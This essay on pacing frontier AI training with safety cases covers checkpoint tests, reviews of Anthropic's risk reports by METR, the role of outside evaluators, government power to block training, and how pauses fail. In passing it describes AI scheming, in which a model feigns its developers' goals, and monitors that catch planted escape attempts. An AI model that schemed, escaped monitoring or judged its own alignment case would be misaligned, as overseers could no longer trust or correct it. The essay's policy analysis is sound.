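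Training would resume only if the copy stayed below the agreed limits, the monitors still caught the planted attempts, and the loss was close to the forecast. A loss well below the forecast should also count as a failure, because it would mean the company understood its model less well than it had argued. Suppose the company predicted that, by the third checkpoint, the copy would break into none of 20 well-defended test systems, and it breaks into three. The run would stay stopped until the company had explained the error and made a new case for continuing, and the company would have to guard or delete the weights in the meantime.

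Five days of tests at each of the four checkpoints would add 20 days to the run. At about 50 million dollars a day, the stops would cost up to 1 billion dollars, or less if the chips did other work during the tests. That is a lot of money, but much less than it would cost to find out on day 120 that nobody can safely use the model.

### Can a company make a convincing case?

Some safety researchers doubt that companies will ever make a "high-assurance" safety case for very capable AI. Such a case might have to show that the total existential risk from a company over its lifetime is below 0.25%. On one estimate, a company that within four years builds AI able to outperform top human experts at nearly everything has less than a 20% chance of making such a case.

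One obstacle is security. The company would have to protect its models against the most determined operations of the most capable governments, and doing so could cripple its productivity. The other main obstacle is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. If every available test looks favorable and brings the estimated chance of scheming down to 3%, the company still needs another piece of evidence strong enough to cut the risk by a factor of 12, to 0.25%. Strict monitoring and containment might provide it, but the same skeptics think there is about a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction is infeasible.

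They also expect a company without a safety case to carry on anyway, since waiting could take years and would put it behind the frontier. Some would even want a relatively responsible company to continue, so that it could use its models to reduce the dangers from other companies.

These estimates concern AI far more capable than the next model may be, and 0.25% is a demanding limit. A case for training as far as the next checkpoint is easier to make. But making that case gets harder with each run, and the reviews of Anthropic's report suggest that companies aren't keeping up.

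In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

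METR reached similar verdicts on Anthropic's arguments about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

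A weak argument that a model is safe may not matter much if the model already exists and the conclusion is right, but before a run starts, people have only the argument to go on. A company also can't justify a much larger run by pointing out that its current models are too limited to do much harm, because the purpose of the run is to remove those limits.

#### The case against pacing by safety cases

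Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, that safety cases are the wrong basis for slowing down at present. Under the system he criticizes, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it, and halts development if it can't. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes might work more slowly than expected.

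Westover thinks that even a perfect test of whether a deployment was dangerous wouldn't solve the problem. Someone could steal a company's algorithms and build the dangerous model. Companies would also have a reason to avoid public releases and risky hacking tests, where a model might be caught misbehaving. The public would then know less about what AI can do. Other countries would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

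According to Westover, nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The cases for safety will therefore be long, confusing and controversial, and auditors will be under great pressure to approve them. He expects companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that auditors might favor some companies or hold safe models back for too long.

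Instead, Westover would start with rules that don't require judging any particular model. For example, a government could ban companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cut the compute they use for that research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, and researchers would try to turn risk assessment into a mature science.

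The cliff objection applies only partly to a safety case for starting a run, since the company has to stop before the dangerous model exists. The objection about judgment applies even more strongly, because there is no model to examine. Westover's rules are easier to enforce, but somebody would still have to decide when to relax them. He wants an international ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, and a government would need something very like a safety case to judge whether that science was good enough.

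#### Amodei's more hopeful view

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed, as in a roll of dice, and thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

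He is right that the risk isn't fixed, and this is a good reason for a review, which can change how the company trains the model. But it doesn't show that the risk can become very small soon. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international agreement because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. METR's reviews make the second complaint hard to dismiss. Anthropic may be making good choices, but it hasn't yet shown outsiders that its methods would reveal its mistakes.

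### Who decides whether the case is good enough?

A company's staff know the most about a planned run, but they also have the most to gain from starting it. Under Anthropic's policy, senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, get a chance to veto big advances in capability. But thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can rewrite the policy at any time, and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". For its August report, Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment assessment. This may catch mistakes, but a misaligned model's review of an argument about its own alignment would be unreliable.

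Outsiders can't check even simple facts about such decisions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run or will see the day it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei published his plan while his company was ahead of its competitors.

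#### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and he compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Under his September pledge, they examine training pipelines as well as finished models, so they could assess a run before it starts. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

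METR's October review shows why access matters. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and the company could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, though it did neither. The November investigation gave METR far more access but left the public with less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment about the evidence they would most want to check.

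Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research center that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

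Evaluators can't currently stop a run, so the point about authority is decisive if that is supposed to be their job. It is less damaging if their job is to find things out. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning several times this year, even while agreeing with its conclusions, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do.

#### Licensed testers and the government

Amodei also wants mandatory tests by government agencies or by organizations those agencies license. With a license, testers wouldn't depend on one company's goodwill. But thezvi observes that the major companies already test their models and use outside testers, and that none of this constrains them unless a bad result has consequences. He also worries that a company could satisfy the law with one document and make its real decisions with another.

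The government would have to impose any consequences. Amodei proposes letting it block internal training, as well as public releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could also block the training of models above certain capability thresholds if safeguards hadn't kept pace. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

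This goes further than his call in June for a power to block releases, since a government could act before a model existed. It also goes further than his company's lobbying. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block anything. The height of that bar matters more than whether the power exists. If officials have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, they could almost never stop a planned run, because they would need evidence about a model that nobody had trained.

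Lifland supports the power to block training but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers that officials make those calls, because a company can't be expected to weigh its profits fairly against public safety. A sensible process would have the company write the safety case, evaluators with full access look for flaws in it, and a public official decide. The official would need expert staff and would sometimes make the wrong decision.

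Passing such a law will be difficult. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to pass a narrower rule that bars companies from training anything more powerful until they fix the security holes through which China can steal model weights. Fixing those holes would then be a legal condition for restarting training, and inspectors could test compliance by trying to break in.

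### How a stop can end badly

A pause with an end date but no condition can end with nothing learned. Suppose a company holds a run for three months on those terms. If the safety team falls behind, a rival releases a better model and customers start to leave, the run will probably begin on the date anyway, and the delay will have done little for safety. A written condition helps only if the company can't easily relax it. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The holds of 2026 had conditions, but the companies wrote the conditions themselves and judged whether they had met them.

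A pause could also fail in the opposite way, by never ending. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who contributed to the 2023 debate on pausing AI, estimated a 10–50% chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He thought this would be substantially worse than a brief pause. He argued that governments could impose such a delay openly or by accident. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close all its plants. In the United States, new nuclear plants are legal, but strict rules helped keep capacity roughly flat from 1990.

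Barnett thought an AI pause would tend to keep getting extended. If a developer has to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions, the developer may fail for decades, because nobody knows how to prove that. Meanwhile the compute overhang grows, and governments become more afraid to end the pause. Enforcement also gets harder as chips and algorithms improve. Barnett estimated that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, which already cost around $1 million in 2023. He feared that preventing such training everywhere might require a global police state. A pause would also delay the cures and wealth that AI could bring.

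Biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the next year, with stricter containment for riskier work. Laboratories could go ahead if they took the required precautions, without having to prove that every experiment was harmless.

One supporter of the 2023 open letter, writing about companies' plans for "responsible scaling", argued that nobody should presume a pause will be temporary, and that it should last until there is a way to assure safety. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't start a run until it shows that the run is safe. There are good reasons to put the burden there. The developer chooses to create the risk, knows the most about it and collects the profits, while people who never agreed to the run would bear most of the harm. Many dangerous industries already work this way. A drug company,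 for example, has to show that a drug is safe enough before selling it.

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be for a very large run. The run goes ahead if critics have the burden and can't demonstrate a danger in a model that doesn't exist yet, and it waits if the developer has the burden. How much the developer must show is a separate question. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects when the benefits outweigh them, and a regulator that demanded certainty would approve nothing. A reviewer who asks for proof that a future model has no hidden motives is in effect asking for a permanent ban, and should justify the request on those terms.

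For a single run, a government could guard against both failures by publishing the conditions before the stop begins and choosing ones the developer can meet through work, such as surviving a month of attacks by professional hackers or catching 300 planted escape attempts in a row. The run would stay on hold until an outside judge agreed that the developer had met them. Every six months, the judge would have to state publicly what evidence was still missing, and lawmakers would vote on whether the conditions still made sense. If it turned out after several years that no achievable evidence would be enough, lawmakers would at least be voting openly on a ban.
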